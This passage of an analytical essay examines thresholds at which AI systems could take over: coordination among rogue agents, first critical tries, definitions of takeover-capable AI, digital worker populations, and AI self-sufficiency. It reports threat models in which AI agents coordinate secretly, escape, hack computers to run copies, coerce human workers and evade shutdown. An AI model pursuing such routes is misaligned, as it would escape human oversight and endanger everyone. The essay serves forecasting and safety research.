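|---|---|---|
| An hour | Coordination | None |
| A month | Coordination, short-term correlation | Short-term correlation |
| Eight months | Coordination, short-term and long-term correlation | Short-term and long-term correlation |

If the agents can plan together in secret, ten of them can strike at the same moment, and being able to stop a single agent quickly doesn't help. If they can't communicate, the speed of the human response matters a great deal. Twenty escapes spread evenly over a week come more than eight hours apart, so people who need only an hour can deal with each agent before the next one escapes. If they need a month, all twenty agents are loose by the end of the week. Twenty escapes spread evenly over a year come about eighteen days apart. People who need a month to deal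 with each agent never face more than two at once, but people who need eight months face ten before the year is half over.

The numbers are arbitrary, but they show that the two defences counter different types of advantage. Blocking communication removes the coordination advantage and leaves both kinds of correlation in place. Faster containment does the reverse. Even the case marked "None" carries some risk, since a war could prompt ten agents to act within the same hour.

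The example also overstates people's strength by treating their capacity as fixed. In practice they would probably use loyal agents to contain rogue ones, so each agent that changed sides would strengthen the attack and weaken the defence. If it takes two loyal agents to contain each rogue agent, and nothing else works, seven rogue agents out of twenty are enough to win, because the remaining thirteen can contain only six.

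If ten of the companies were running copies of the same model, and the copies shared a goal, Carlsmith would count the copies as one agent with a unilateral advantage. Since many companies can license the same model, what seem to be many separate AI systems may be only a few agents in his sense.

Carlsmith compares all this with human society, where nobody today could take over the world without other people's cooperation. Some groups may already have something like a coordination or correlation advantage, though, at least within a single country. A country's soldiers, for example, could presumably overthrow its government if they all agreed to. He asks how much of people's comfort about such groups rests on the groups' good motives, how much on other factors, and whether those factors would apply to AI. Soldiers differ in their politics and have families to worry about, and thousands of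 them would struggle to plot in secret. AI agents built from the same model might differ much less, in which case the human record is only weakly reassuring.

### Why there are at least four dates

A forecaster who is asked when AI could take over can therefore give at least four answers, one for each type. The dates are partly ordered:

*T*(short-term) ≤ *T*(long-term) ≤ *T*(unilateral)

*T*(coordination) ≤ *T*(unilateral)

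Carlsmith treats an agent that could win alone as a set of one. If the same applies to correlation, the unilateral date cannot come before any of the others. The long-term date cannot come before the short-term one, because people who would lose to twenty escapes spread over a year would also lose to the same twenty in a week. The coordination and short-term dates could come in either order. If companies let their agents exchange messages freely, the agents might be able to win by careful planning long before they could win by accident. If companies isolate their agents, the coordination date may never come, though the short-term date still could.

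The gaps between the dates depend on how AI develops. With very fast progress inside one company, all four could fall on the same day. If many developers advance together, a group of agents might be able to take over years before any single agent could. An advantage can also disappear, for example if people find a quicker way to detect escaped agents. Carlsmith notes that there may be no clear day when an advantage arrives, just a succession of AI systems, each a little more likely to succeed than the last. Setting a date therefore also requires choosing a probability of success.

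### The first critical try

When AI systems gain any of these advantages, people start to depend on how those systems choose to behave. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues that people must get alignment (giving AI systems the aims their makers intend) right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI intelligent enough that it would kill everyone if its aims were wrong. He thinks people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

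Carlsmith ties the phrase "first critical try" to decisive advantage, so each of his four types of advantage has its own first critical try. People may not know when such a try is happening, and further tries will follow as systems become more capable.

He also thinks the idea needs careful handling, because critical tries are in a sense everywhere. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water has one chance to find out whether it contains a deadly poison, and cannot learn from failure. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. Having only one try is alarming when failure is reasonably likely, and calling something a critical try doesn't show that failure is likely. The first try isn't special either, since people who could not recover from any failure have to succeed every time.

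People can still learn from failures that leave them in control. They might catch an AI attempting a takeover and study what went wrong. They also sometimes get difficult things right the first time. Carlsmith gives the example of the Moon landing, which he thinks succeeded because people first worked in safer conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. Two Apollo crews had flown around the Moon before a third landed on it.

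Rehearsal doesn't always work. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe that went silent after eleven months of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had plenty of experience with rockets, but not with that engine after eleven months in space. They could at least investigate afterwards and build another probe.

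In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) argues that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second, pointing to small-scale models of alignment failure that researchers can already study. He worries that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time.

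People still disagree about how much the earlier lessons will carry over. Carlsmith's later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that nobody can safely and directly test whether an AI would refuse a real chance to take control, because the test would have to give it that chance. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold beyond which it is too late to recover. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* similarly argues that methods that worked on GPT-3 do not have to work on GPT-5.4, because they only have to keep working across each small step from one model to the next.

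A commenter on the 2026 post replied that danger can stay close to zero through many small steps and then rise steeply, even if capabilities improve at a steady rate. In the example of the twenty agents, going from eight rogue agents to nine changes little, but going from nine to ten, an equally small step, means that people lose. Small steps make it easier to predict how the next model will behave, but they help less with the most important change, which is that an AI now has a real chance of winning.

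Commenting on Carlsmith's 2024 post, titotal pointed out that nobody can reliably tell in advance which try is critical, or whether a try becomes critical when the AI's chance of winning is 50, 90 or 99 percent. The AI cannot be sure either. An overcautious AI might pass up its first real opportunity, and people would then survive their first critical try with a hostile system still running. For these reasons titotal would drop the phrase "first critical try" and speak only of decisive strategic advantage, although the question about probability applies to that term too.

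Another commenter, Linch, argued that critical tries and decisive advantage are separable. Suppose people make unaligned AI systems an integral part of the world economy and realise five years later that they cannot undo it. The critical try would be the decision to deploy them, and better defences against an AI coup would not change that. The case resembles Kokotajlo's point of no return, which can also come before any AI is able to take over.

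## Takeover-capable AI and the search for a usable test

Takeover-capable AI is AI with a substantial chance of succeeding at taking over the world. The definition uses a probability because nobody can know in advance whether an attempt would succeed. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and a commenter debated online how to make this definition precise enough to apply to real systems.

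### One chance in four, with no rivals

Greenblatt's first definition required a more than 25 percent chance of successful takeover if no other actor had access to powerful AI. It counted takeovers in which the AI escaped and built a more powerful AI under its own control, which then took over. It also counted those in which the AI helped its developers seize power or worked with an adversary of the United States.

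Setting aside rival AIs lets a forecaster judge one AI without guessing what everyone else will have built. Otherwise the forecast would need those guesses, because an AI's chance of success depends on what opposes it, and the strongest opposition may be other AI systems.

The commenter objected that the chance of takeover would come mostly from this assumption and very little from the starting model. Suppose one company has the best current model and nobody else will have powerful AI. The company can spend years improving its systems while its competitors stand still, and by the end it might well have more than a 25 percent chance of taking over if it wanted to. A hostile state in the same position might too. On this reading, the models of 2025 may already have been takeover-capable, which Greenblatt evidently did not intend.

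The commenter considered that those models might not count because people could only use them as tools, whereas the definition was about AI that "assists" or "partners with" someone. But the commenter thought a more promising fix was to require that the AI itself have more than a 25 percent chance of ending up in power. People could help it, knowingly or because it had manipulated them, as long as the AI held power at the end. That would clearly exclude the systems of 2025. It would also exclude a coup by people who use AI and stay in charge of it, which the commenter doubted Greenblatt wanted.

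### Comparing the risk in two worlds

The commenter also proposed two replacements that do not mention an AI's chance of success. Each concerns the damage from one mistake, either letting an adversary steal a model or letting a power-seeking model operate without effective control. A forecaster estimates the probability of an AI-assisted takeover with and without the mistake, all else being equal. The mistake is catastrophic if it makes takeover significantly more likely, and the commenter suggested a doubling of the probability as the threshold.

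For theft, in the first world the leading AI projects immediately acquire good enough security to protect their future models. The second world is the same except that thieves take the projects' current model weights before that security is in place. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

The comparison assumes good security in both worlds afterwards to isolate the harm from this one theft. If security stayed poor in both, thieves would probably steal a later model anyway, and losing the current one would seem to matter little. If it stayed poor only in the world with the theft, the comparison would also include the harm from every later theft.

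An example with invented numbers shows how the test produces a date. Suppose the chance of takeover is 10 percent without a theft and 11 percent if thieves take this year's model, which is soon out of date. The theft multiplies the risk by 1.1, so it is harmful but not catastrophic. Two years later, the best model can do much of the work of building its successor. The risk without a theft is still 10 percent, but with one it is 24 percent, because the thieves can now use the stolen model to develop stronger systems. Theft now multiplies the risk by 2.4, so it became catastrophic at some point in those two years.

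Doubling is a poor threshold, however, when the starting risk is very low or very high. If the risk without a theft were one in a million, a theft that raised it to two in a million would count as catastrophic. If the risk were already 60 percent, no theft could double it, so even one that made takeover certain would not count. The commenter offered doubling only as an example, so forecasters could avoid both problems by requiring a minimum increase in percentage points instead.

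The test for uncontrolled models similarly compares two worlds. In the first, the leading projects immediately become good at judging the risk from power-seeking and never again deploy a model they should have held back. In the second, this happens six months later. If the delay at least doubles the risk of takeover, leaving power-seeking models unchecked has become catastrophic.

The commenter specified good judgement about deployment rather than skill at making models safe. A company may know that its model is misaligned and still have to choose between deploying it and losing to competitors. If the commenter had assumed that every company could build a safe and competitive model, the comparison would have left out that danger.

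This second test identifies a period rather than a particular model. Companies may release several models in six months, and the last one may cause all the extra risk, so the threshold could be reached up to six months before anyone has a dangerous model. That is a drawback for a forecaster who wants to classify a particular system, but useful to a company deciding when to tighten its rules.

Greenblatt agreed that his own definition was problematic and made the situation hard to reason about, but he had deliberately rejected notions like the commenter's because they seemed even worse to think about. Such notions are hard to apply because a forecaster has to estimate the risk in two worlds, neither of which may ever exist, and do so again for each new model. However, comparisons can be easier than absolute estimates, which supports the commenter's approach. Someone who has no idea whether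 the overall risk is 5 percent or 20 percent might still be confident that the theft of a weak model would barely change it.

### When intervention may come too late

Greenblatt then offered a definition he preferred, under which AI is takeover-capable if a takeover would remain plausible despite every feasible intervention people could make over the next few months in institutions known to be under human control. The AI may be able to take over by itself, or a group of people may be able to use it to take over too quickly for anyone to intervene.

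He gave an example of an AI that would not qualify as takeover-capable. Copies of a model are running inside OpenAI without the company's oversight and may be able to do a lot of damage there, but outsiders could still defeat a takeover attempt by forcing OpenAI to improve its security and controls substantially. Once an AI is takeover-capable, warning the world is much less useful, because the institutions that would respond can no longer do enough.

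The revised definition is more practical than the first because it refers to existing institutions and a period that people can plan for. A government could examine what it could do in three months and whether that would be enough. The definition also sets a lower bar than prepotence does, since an AI can meet it when no government could feasibly stop the AI, even if a perfectly united humanity could.

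But "feasible" interventions could mean those that institutions could carry out, or only those they might realistically choose. Suppose a government has the legal power and the engineers to shut down every large data centre in its territory, but is very unlikely to do so. On the first reading, the AI is not takeover-capable as long as a shutdown would work. On the second, the same AI may already qualify, and a change of government could make the date at which an AI qualifies earlier or later.

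The commenter also asked what intervention would keep China's chance of takeover below 25 percent if no other country could build powerful AI. Other countries could cut off its supply of chips, but China could develop its own supply chains and put its factories and data centres underground. Stopping it permanently would be extremely difficult and costly. The commenter concluded that Greenblatt had to either count a delay as successful prevention or accept very drastic measures as feasible.

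Greenblatt replied that he meant delay to be enough. He was trying to identify the point at which aggressive intervention by many parties might still come too late. That answers the objection about China, but it leaves open how long a delay must be. Postponing a takeover by three weeks achieves nothing important unless people can use that time. A ten-year postponement might give them time to build defences or learn to make AI safe. The definition would be clearer if a delay counted only when people could renew it or use it to remove the danger. But if delay didn't count at all, the definition would have the same fault as the first one, because almost any determined state would qualify given enough time.

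### How likely must success be?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone and cannot resist people's attempts to change its goals, and "after", when it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". A reader commenting on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* interprets "after" as the point at which AI has about a 95 percent or greater chance of succeeding if it tries to take over.

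The two descriptions leave a gap. An AI with an even chance of killing everyone does not clearly fit either one, and neither does an AI that can prevent people from retraining it but would lose any wider conflict. Another commenter expects the range of abilities between the two to be narrow, and thinks developers might skip it altogether with a much stronger new model. The commenter compares it to exponential processes, which die out if each step multiplies them by slightly less than one and grow without limit if the factor is slightly more than one. The comparison shows how a small difference could have a large effect, but it is not evidence that takeover works this way. People can respond as an AI gains power, which changes the process while it is under way.

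Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who wrote the non-review, doubts that "take over" is clear enough to draw such a line. He writes that control of the United States would presumably be enough, but control of North Korea might be too, since a hostile government already rules it and most other states won't risk a nuclear confrontation to remove it. Control of a company that kept growing might also be enough. An AI that ruled one nuclear-armed state would not have disempowered humanity, since humans would still run everything else. But if it could plausibly expand from there and nobody could dislodge it, it would probably be takeover-capable by Greenblatt's revised definition.

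Barak expects that, if progress continues on its current path, many AI models will eventually be so deeply integrated into infrastructure that they could cause damage up to the level of extinction if all of them turned malicious at once. But he objects to treating the arrival of this capability as a single event with one date.

The date depends heavily on the chance of success that the definition requires. A commenter on the non-review describes a toy model in which an AI's estimate of its own chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, so it reaches 95 percent 70 days after it reaches 25 percent. At one point a month, the same rise would take almost six years.

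A steady rise in percentage points is unlikely to continue all the way, since the last obstacles may be the hardest. Another simple assumption is that the odds of success double at regular intervals. A 25 percent chance is odds of 1 to 3, and a 95 percent chance is odds of 19 to 1, which is 57 times as high. That takes nearly six doublings:

log₂(57) ≈ 5.8

The two dates are about six months apart if the odds double every month, and almost three years apart if they double every six months. If a company replaces a model that has a 10 percent chance with one that has a 97 percent chance, both dates fall on the day the new model arrives. The choice of threshold therefore matters most when progress is slow or defences keep improving alongside the AI.

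The argument for the higher threshold is that good behaviour by an AI that would probably fail to take over may be little evidence of how an AI would behave if it were almost sure to succeed. The reader who suggested 95 percent accepts that an AI might attempt a takeover with a much smaller chance of success, as the desperate AIs do in Sotala's scenario, but people would still not have seen how an AI behaves when it is confident of success.

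A 95 percent threshold is far too late for deciding when to take precautions. Even a 25 percent chance of permanently losing control is a grave danger, and *Giving AIs safe motivations* sets the threshold lower still, counting an option as dangerous if it would let an AI cause a loss of control "with non-trivial probability". Carlsmith also describes "global vulnerability conditions", in which humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to seek it, because people actively restrict what those systems can do, or both. These conditions could hold even if an AI's chance of success were close to zero, provided it stayed that low only because people were constantly guarding against a takeover.

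It also matters whose estimate the probability is. The toy model uses the AI's own estimate, because that is what would influence its decision. The commenter imagines a company that tricks an AI about its chances and also adds security, so that the AI overestimates its chances by five percentage points. An AI that would act at 23 percent then acts when its real chance is 18 percent, and if people contain it, they can study what it did. Greenblatt's 25 percent is an outside forecaster's estimate, which reflects the forecaster's ignorance as well as the AI's abilities. Suppose a forecaster is sure that an AI would win if a certain defence had a flaw and lose otherwise, and puts the chance of a flaw at 30 percent. The AI counts as takeover-capable. If engineers then check the defence and find it sound, the AI no longer counts as takeover-capable, although neither it nor the defence has changed.

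### Three imagined systems

The same AI can meet one definition and not another. In these three invented cases, "decisive advantage" means the unilateral kind described in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, and "takeover-capable" follows Greenblatt's revised definition, with a takeover counting as plausible if its chance of success is above 25 percent.

- **The obedient planner** could take over the world almost without fail. Its owners use it to design medicines, it does only what they ask, and its deployment leaves the world much as it was.
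- **The long shot** does similar work just as obediently. If it tried to take over, it would have a 30 percent chance of success even after governments had done everything feasible to stop it.
- **The copying machines** are simple robots that mine ore and build more of themselves. They make no plans and nobody directs them, but they are covering the continents, and even a united humanity could not stop them.

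| System | Prepotent? | Decisive advantage? | Takeover-capable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient planner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Long shot | No | No | Yes |
| Copying machines | Yes | No | No |

The copying machines are prepotent because of their effect on the Earth. They have no decisive advantage because they cannot try to take over, and they are not takeover-capable because nobody is seizing control. But they may still leave people with no say in their own future, so a forecaster who watched only for takeover would miss them.

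The obedient planner is the reverse case. It fails the test for prepotence only because of how its owners use it. If they told it to rebuild the planet and let nobody interfere, it would become prepotent without gaining any new ability.

The long shot is the only case that counts as takeover-capable but lacks a decisive advantage. If the required chance were 95 percent instead of 25, it would no longer be takeover-capable, and the last two columns would be identical.

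## Which abilities would be enough

The copying machines would fail almost any test of general intelligence, yet they could disempower humanity. Conversely, an AI could do most office work better than people and still have no realistic chance of taking over.

The definition of AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its panel, for example, covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. An AI could meet it without being able to repair a power line. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which draws on the International AI Safety Report, lists what AI would have to get much better at: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Many jobs involve planning, but an AI might meet the definition without being able to hide its actions from supervisors, since few employers pay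 for that.

Nick Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" are a more direct attempt to name the abilities that matter. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, summarises them as improving AI, hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning better than any human, and inventing weapons that could defeat human armies. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence with all of them. Critch and Krueger think far less might be enough, possibly any one of technological autonomy, replication speed or social acumen.

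### How one ability could lead to others

A narrow ability is most dangerous when an AI can use it to get what it lacks. Karnofsky describes a world in which people cautiously run very few human-level AI systems, so most computers are free for other uses. An AI that could break into enough of them could run many copies of itself, earn money and recruit human helpers. The researcher Carl Shulman calls this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The AI's hacking ability would determine whether it got loose, but it could exploit its freedom only because it was human-level at everything else. A program that was good only at hacking would be closer to an ordinary computer virus.

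AI research is probably a better candidate for a narrow ability that would be enough on its own, because an AI that could do it could build a successor with the other abilities. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt argues that AI is likely to become especially good at this work because companies can train models on many small research tasks and score the results automatically, and because separate improvements usually add up. Once AI matches the best human researchers, he expects roughly four or five years of progress in one year. He thinks the resulting systems could start work at a chip manufacturer or in politics and learn on the job.

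The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that skill at research would carry over so well. He said models became good at programming largely because experts had produced training material for it, and he did not see how AI would learn to run a company or win over a president without something similar. He thought a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replied that most fields are fairly shallow, and that a fast learner with time to practise and consult people would do well. He estimated that a leading 2026 model can understand a large codebase within an hour about as well as a person would after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Models from a year or two earlier could match perhaps a day of human study.

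The example supports Greenblatt less than it seems to. The AI can read all the code, but much of what a politician needs to know is in other people's heads, and they may not want to share it. An AI could still learn by trying, but failed attempts to gain power would warn people. If Patel is right, AI could advance rapidly in research for some time and still be unable to take over.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

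Karnofsky's own argument supposes that AI systems are only about as capable as people, with no extraordinary abilities, and he works out how many of them there could be. In his example, a company develops a system that can do anything a person working remotely could do. Training it takes a huge amount of computing, but running each copy takes relatively little, so the computers that trained the system can run a very large number of copies.

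He based his figures on a report by Cotra that estimated the computing needed for transformative AI. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for running each copy:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the company could run about 317 million copies for a year, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

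The arithmetic is correct, but it understates the workforce in one respect, because the copies can work around the clock. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 317 million copies would work as many hours as 1.4 billion full-time employees.

The inputs are less certain. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate, and that the training run uses ten times the computing available in the report's forecast for 2036, the date in his example. With the report's central figures for both, the number of copies falls to about 3 million. Karnofsky notes that he chose his figures to suit a fairly early date, and that the report's central assumptions about how much training human-level AI requires would give more copies, but at a later date.

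*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized* explains why using more computing to train a model tends to mean that more copies of it can be run. Developers make a model more capable by giving it more parameters (the numbers it learns) and more training data. If they increase both tenfold, training takes a hundred times as much computing, but each copy takes only ten times as much to run. The computers that trained the larger model can therefore run ten times as many copies of it as the smaller model's training computers could run of the smaller model.

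### The same sum with current figures

Training runs are still far smaller than the one Karnofsky imagined. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, based on how many chips a company could power for three months. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ and projects 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028. The table divides each amount by the compute needed to run a model and converts the result to years.

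| Case | Computing available (FLOP) | Running cost per copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's example | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| Largest training runs of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 410,000 |
| Projected training run of 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 6.3 million |
| Karnofsky's example, with copies 100 times as costly | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 3.2 million |

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, it would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in a little over four years, well before 2036, if companies could get enough money and electricity.

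Karnofsky's estimate of running costs looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the output of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, with the amount of thinking people do. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in an eight-hour day. GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, which would match the output of 80 million people. But the model often uses more tokens than a person for the same task. On software tasks that take people an hour, it used between 100,000 and 1 million, which reduces the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

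OpenAI was using about 10²⁵ FLOP a day to run models. At Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that is enough for about 3.5 million eight-hour days of work, half of Epoch AI's figure. The interval is so wide that the close match is partly luck. The AI workers in Epoch AI's estimate match people only on tasks that AI could already do, so they are not the human-level systems in Karnofsky's example.

The chips for 300 million such workers may already exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and OpenAI was using 480,000 to run its models. If all 20 million did the same work equally well, they would support about 290 million digital workers. A developer whose human-level AI took as little computing power to run as GPT-5 could therefore reach Karnofsky's population without a 10³⁰ FLOP training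 run, but only by obtaining nearly all the AI chips that others have.

However, human-level AI may be much more expensive to run. Developers now improve results partly by having a model do more computing on each task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that if the computing per task rises a hundredfold, the same chips can run only 1 percent as many copies, as in the last row of the table. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Companies would then have little reason to run them in large numbers, and researchers could study them before they spread. The evidence from prices so far is mixed. Greenblatt says that GPT-4 cost about $30 per million tokens and that Anthropic's far more capable Mythos costs about $50, but models that reason at length also use more tokens on each task.

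Speed can make up for a smaller population of AIs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power. Fifty million copies at human speed would do as much thinking, but they would take longer on any task whose steps must be done in order.

### From a large population to a takeover

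Karnofsky compares his AI population to a planet of skilled people trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. People on Earth could switch off the servers, but he expects that a large enough AI population would find human allies and property where it would be safe from shutdown, and eventually acquire weapons. He assumes that the AI systems coordinate against humanity, and leaves the reasons they would do so to other essays.

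The step from numbers to victory is the least certain part of the argument. People would still outnumber 300 million copies, so Karnofsky relies on further growth, in which the AI systems earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. Copies of a single model are also less useful than an equal number of different people because they share the same blind spots, so if one cannot work out how to do something essential, millions more may not help.

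An AI population far too small to overpower humanity might still be large enough to speed up AI research a great deal, if it was good enough at the work and had enough chips left over for experiments. Epoch AI observes that 7 million digital workers would be a tiny addition to the world's workforce, but the leading AI laboratories employ only about 10,000 people between them.

### RAND's conditions for extinction

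Researchers at RAND set a much higher bar in 2025, when they studied what it would take for AI to kill everyone. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they wanted to know only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

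Humans are hard to drive extinct because they are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team, which found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The team could not rule out extinction from disease or determine whether it was likely. It judged that deliberately changing the climate could threaten extinction, which might disprove the hypothesis, although it was unclear what AI would contribute.

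In every scenario, the AI would have to meet four conditions:

- It has the objective of causing human extinction.
- It can control the physical systems that create the threat.
- It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection for long enough to succeed.
- It can keep operating without human maintainers, because it would have to deal with the survivors after society had collapsed.

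The team concluded that an AI would have to meet all four of these conditions to cause extinction. Vermeer writes that each scenario would be immensely challenging to carry out and that none could happen by accident. But he finds it plausible that someone could create an AI that met all four, perhaps without intending to.

His point about accidents covers only the threats that the team studied. In Critch and Krueger's human fragility argument, people die as a side effect of machine industry that keeps expanding, even if no one intends it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, similarly objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the team gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to these three methods.

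The group's main objection is that an AI does not have to kill everyone to take control. It cites the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. The group argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause human extinction by any means and over any period.

The Dutch example makes conquest look too easy. The German army had already invaded when the bombs fell, and it had soldiers to occupy the country, whereas an AI would need people or machines to occupy it. The objection to RAND's conditions is still sound, because they describe extinction and a takeover requires less. An objective is not an ability, so it does not belong in a test of what an AI could do. An AI seeking control would still need influence over physical systems, and would probably have to deceive people for a time. It could leave its human maintainers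 alive, so it would not need to manage without them.

### Cotra's ladder

AIs would need a very wide range of abilities to manage without human maintainers. In Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI*, machines would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and then chips, and build the robots that do all this. Over time they would have to replace materials that ran out and cope with pollution from their own factories, which she thinks would require new science. They would also need equipment already in place. If people had kept doing the physical work at power stations, an AI that knew how to do that work might not have enough robots when it needed them.

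Cotra's three thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy measure how far a field has moved towards independence from people. Each one depends on what would happen if all the people, or all the AI systems, disappeared from the field. Suppose that people and AI together make 100 chips a day. These invented figures show how many chips a day would still be made in each case.

| Stage | Chips a day without people | Chips a day without AI |
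|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 40 |
| Parity | 35 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 5 |

The two losses do not have to add up to 100 percent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra estimates that in farming, losing the machines would cut output by well over 90 percent, and losing the people would cut it by 100 percent.

She expects AI research to pass all three thresholds before AI production does. Adequacy in research may be hard to notice, since no company would hand its research over to machines that could barely do it. Once AI is past supremacy in research, she expects it to be able to learn new skills, including how to operate robots and make chips, from far less data than today's models need. Moving through the stages of production would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

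Lee's doubts, in his debate with Cotra, are mostly about that last step. Robot hands are still much worse than human hands, and a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is not worth buying. Workers also know things that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies would profit from training AI on what those workers know, and that a good enough learner could work out the rest by trial and error.

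Lee also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the remainder, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. A supply chain that was 99 percent automated would be very productive, but it might not be self-sufficient, because it could stop completely if the people left.

### How dependence restrains an AI

An AI that needs people for any essential step has to keep them alive and cooperative. How strongly this restrains it depends on how many people it needs. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions, which is far too many to recruit in secret. If the number fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, she says, a small group of willing defectors or coerced workers might be enough. Lee doubts it will fall that far because the work is so widely scattered. For example, a material mined in Chile requires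 someone at the mine.

Self-sufficiency would remove this restraint, but it would not make a takeover easy. The definition assumes that everyone has died, whereas in a real takeover the machines would face living opponents, many of them with AI. In the table, machines that broke away at adequacy would make one chip a day, while people without any AI would make forty. Past parity, the machines would produce more than the people, provided that every AI changed sides. At supremacy, the machines would lose no output by breaking away, because working with people only slowed them down.

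Chip production is a crude measure of strength in a conflict, but Cotra argues that AIs supreme in AI production would be supreme in almost everything physical. AI production takes such varied skills that people would by then be no help in any contest with a measurable physical result, such as mining ore or blowing something up. Every country would also depend entirely on automated armed forces. She therefore puts an easy takeover "well past the point of barely self-sufficient AI".

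### Taking control first

An AI might attempt a takeover before it was easy, or even before the AI could survive without people. Cotra allows for this, and Lee, who is much more sceptical about robots, agrees that it is possible in theory. He imagines an AI that makes all the important decisions for a society, while people wearing cameras and earpieces do exactly as it tells them. He thinks this could be feasible a decade or more before robots can replace people. It would take tens of millions of workers, though, and he hopes they would refuse.

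History gives some reason to doubt that they would. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled, yet many have stayed in power for decades. Workers can bring down a government by stopping work together, but anyone who stops alone risks punishment and achieves little. An AI that could watch everyone and decide who received food might be able to keep workers from organising. But human rulers have soldiers and police to enforce their orders. An AI with few robots would need people for that too, and would have to give them a reason to stay loyal.

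The AI would need human workers' loyalty only until it had built replacements for them. Cotra notes that AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure, perhaps in secret. In that case, a forecaster who treated self-sufficiency as a precondition for takeover would predict too late a date for it. Until the replacements were ready, people could still stop the AI by refusing to work, though they might have to give up their own electricity and food supplies.

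## How defences move the threshold

If people can live for a month without electricity, they can cut the power to an AI and get through the outage. Stocks of food and fuel would therefore make a takeover less likely to succeed, even if the AI stayed the same. Whether an AI could disempower humanity depends on the world it faces as well as on the AI itself.

A model that was above the threshold when it was new may later be below it, without having changed, because defences have improved. Suppose a company trains a model, stores it and runs it again ten years later. When the model was new, insecure software ran most power grids, and no official had the authority to close a data centre. Since then, engineers have replaced the software and governments have practised shutdowns. If a war later wrecked such defences, a model that had been below the threshold could end up above it.

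### A simple model of the margin

A simple model shows what this does to dates. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the units correspond to nothing anyone can measure. An AI's margin is its capability, plus its access to the means of acting on the world, minus the defences it faces:

margin = capability + access − defences

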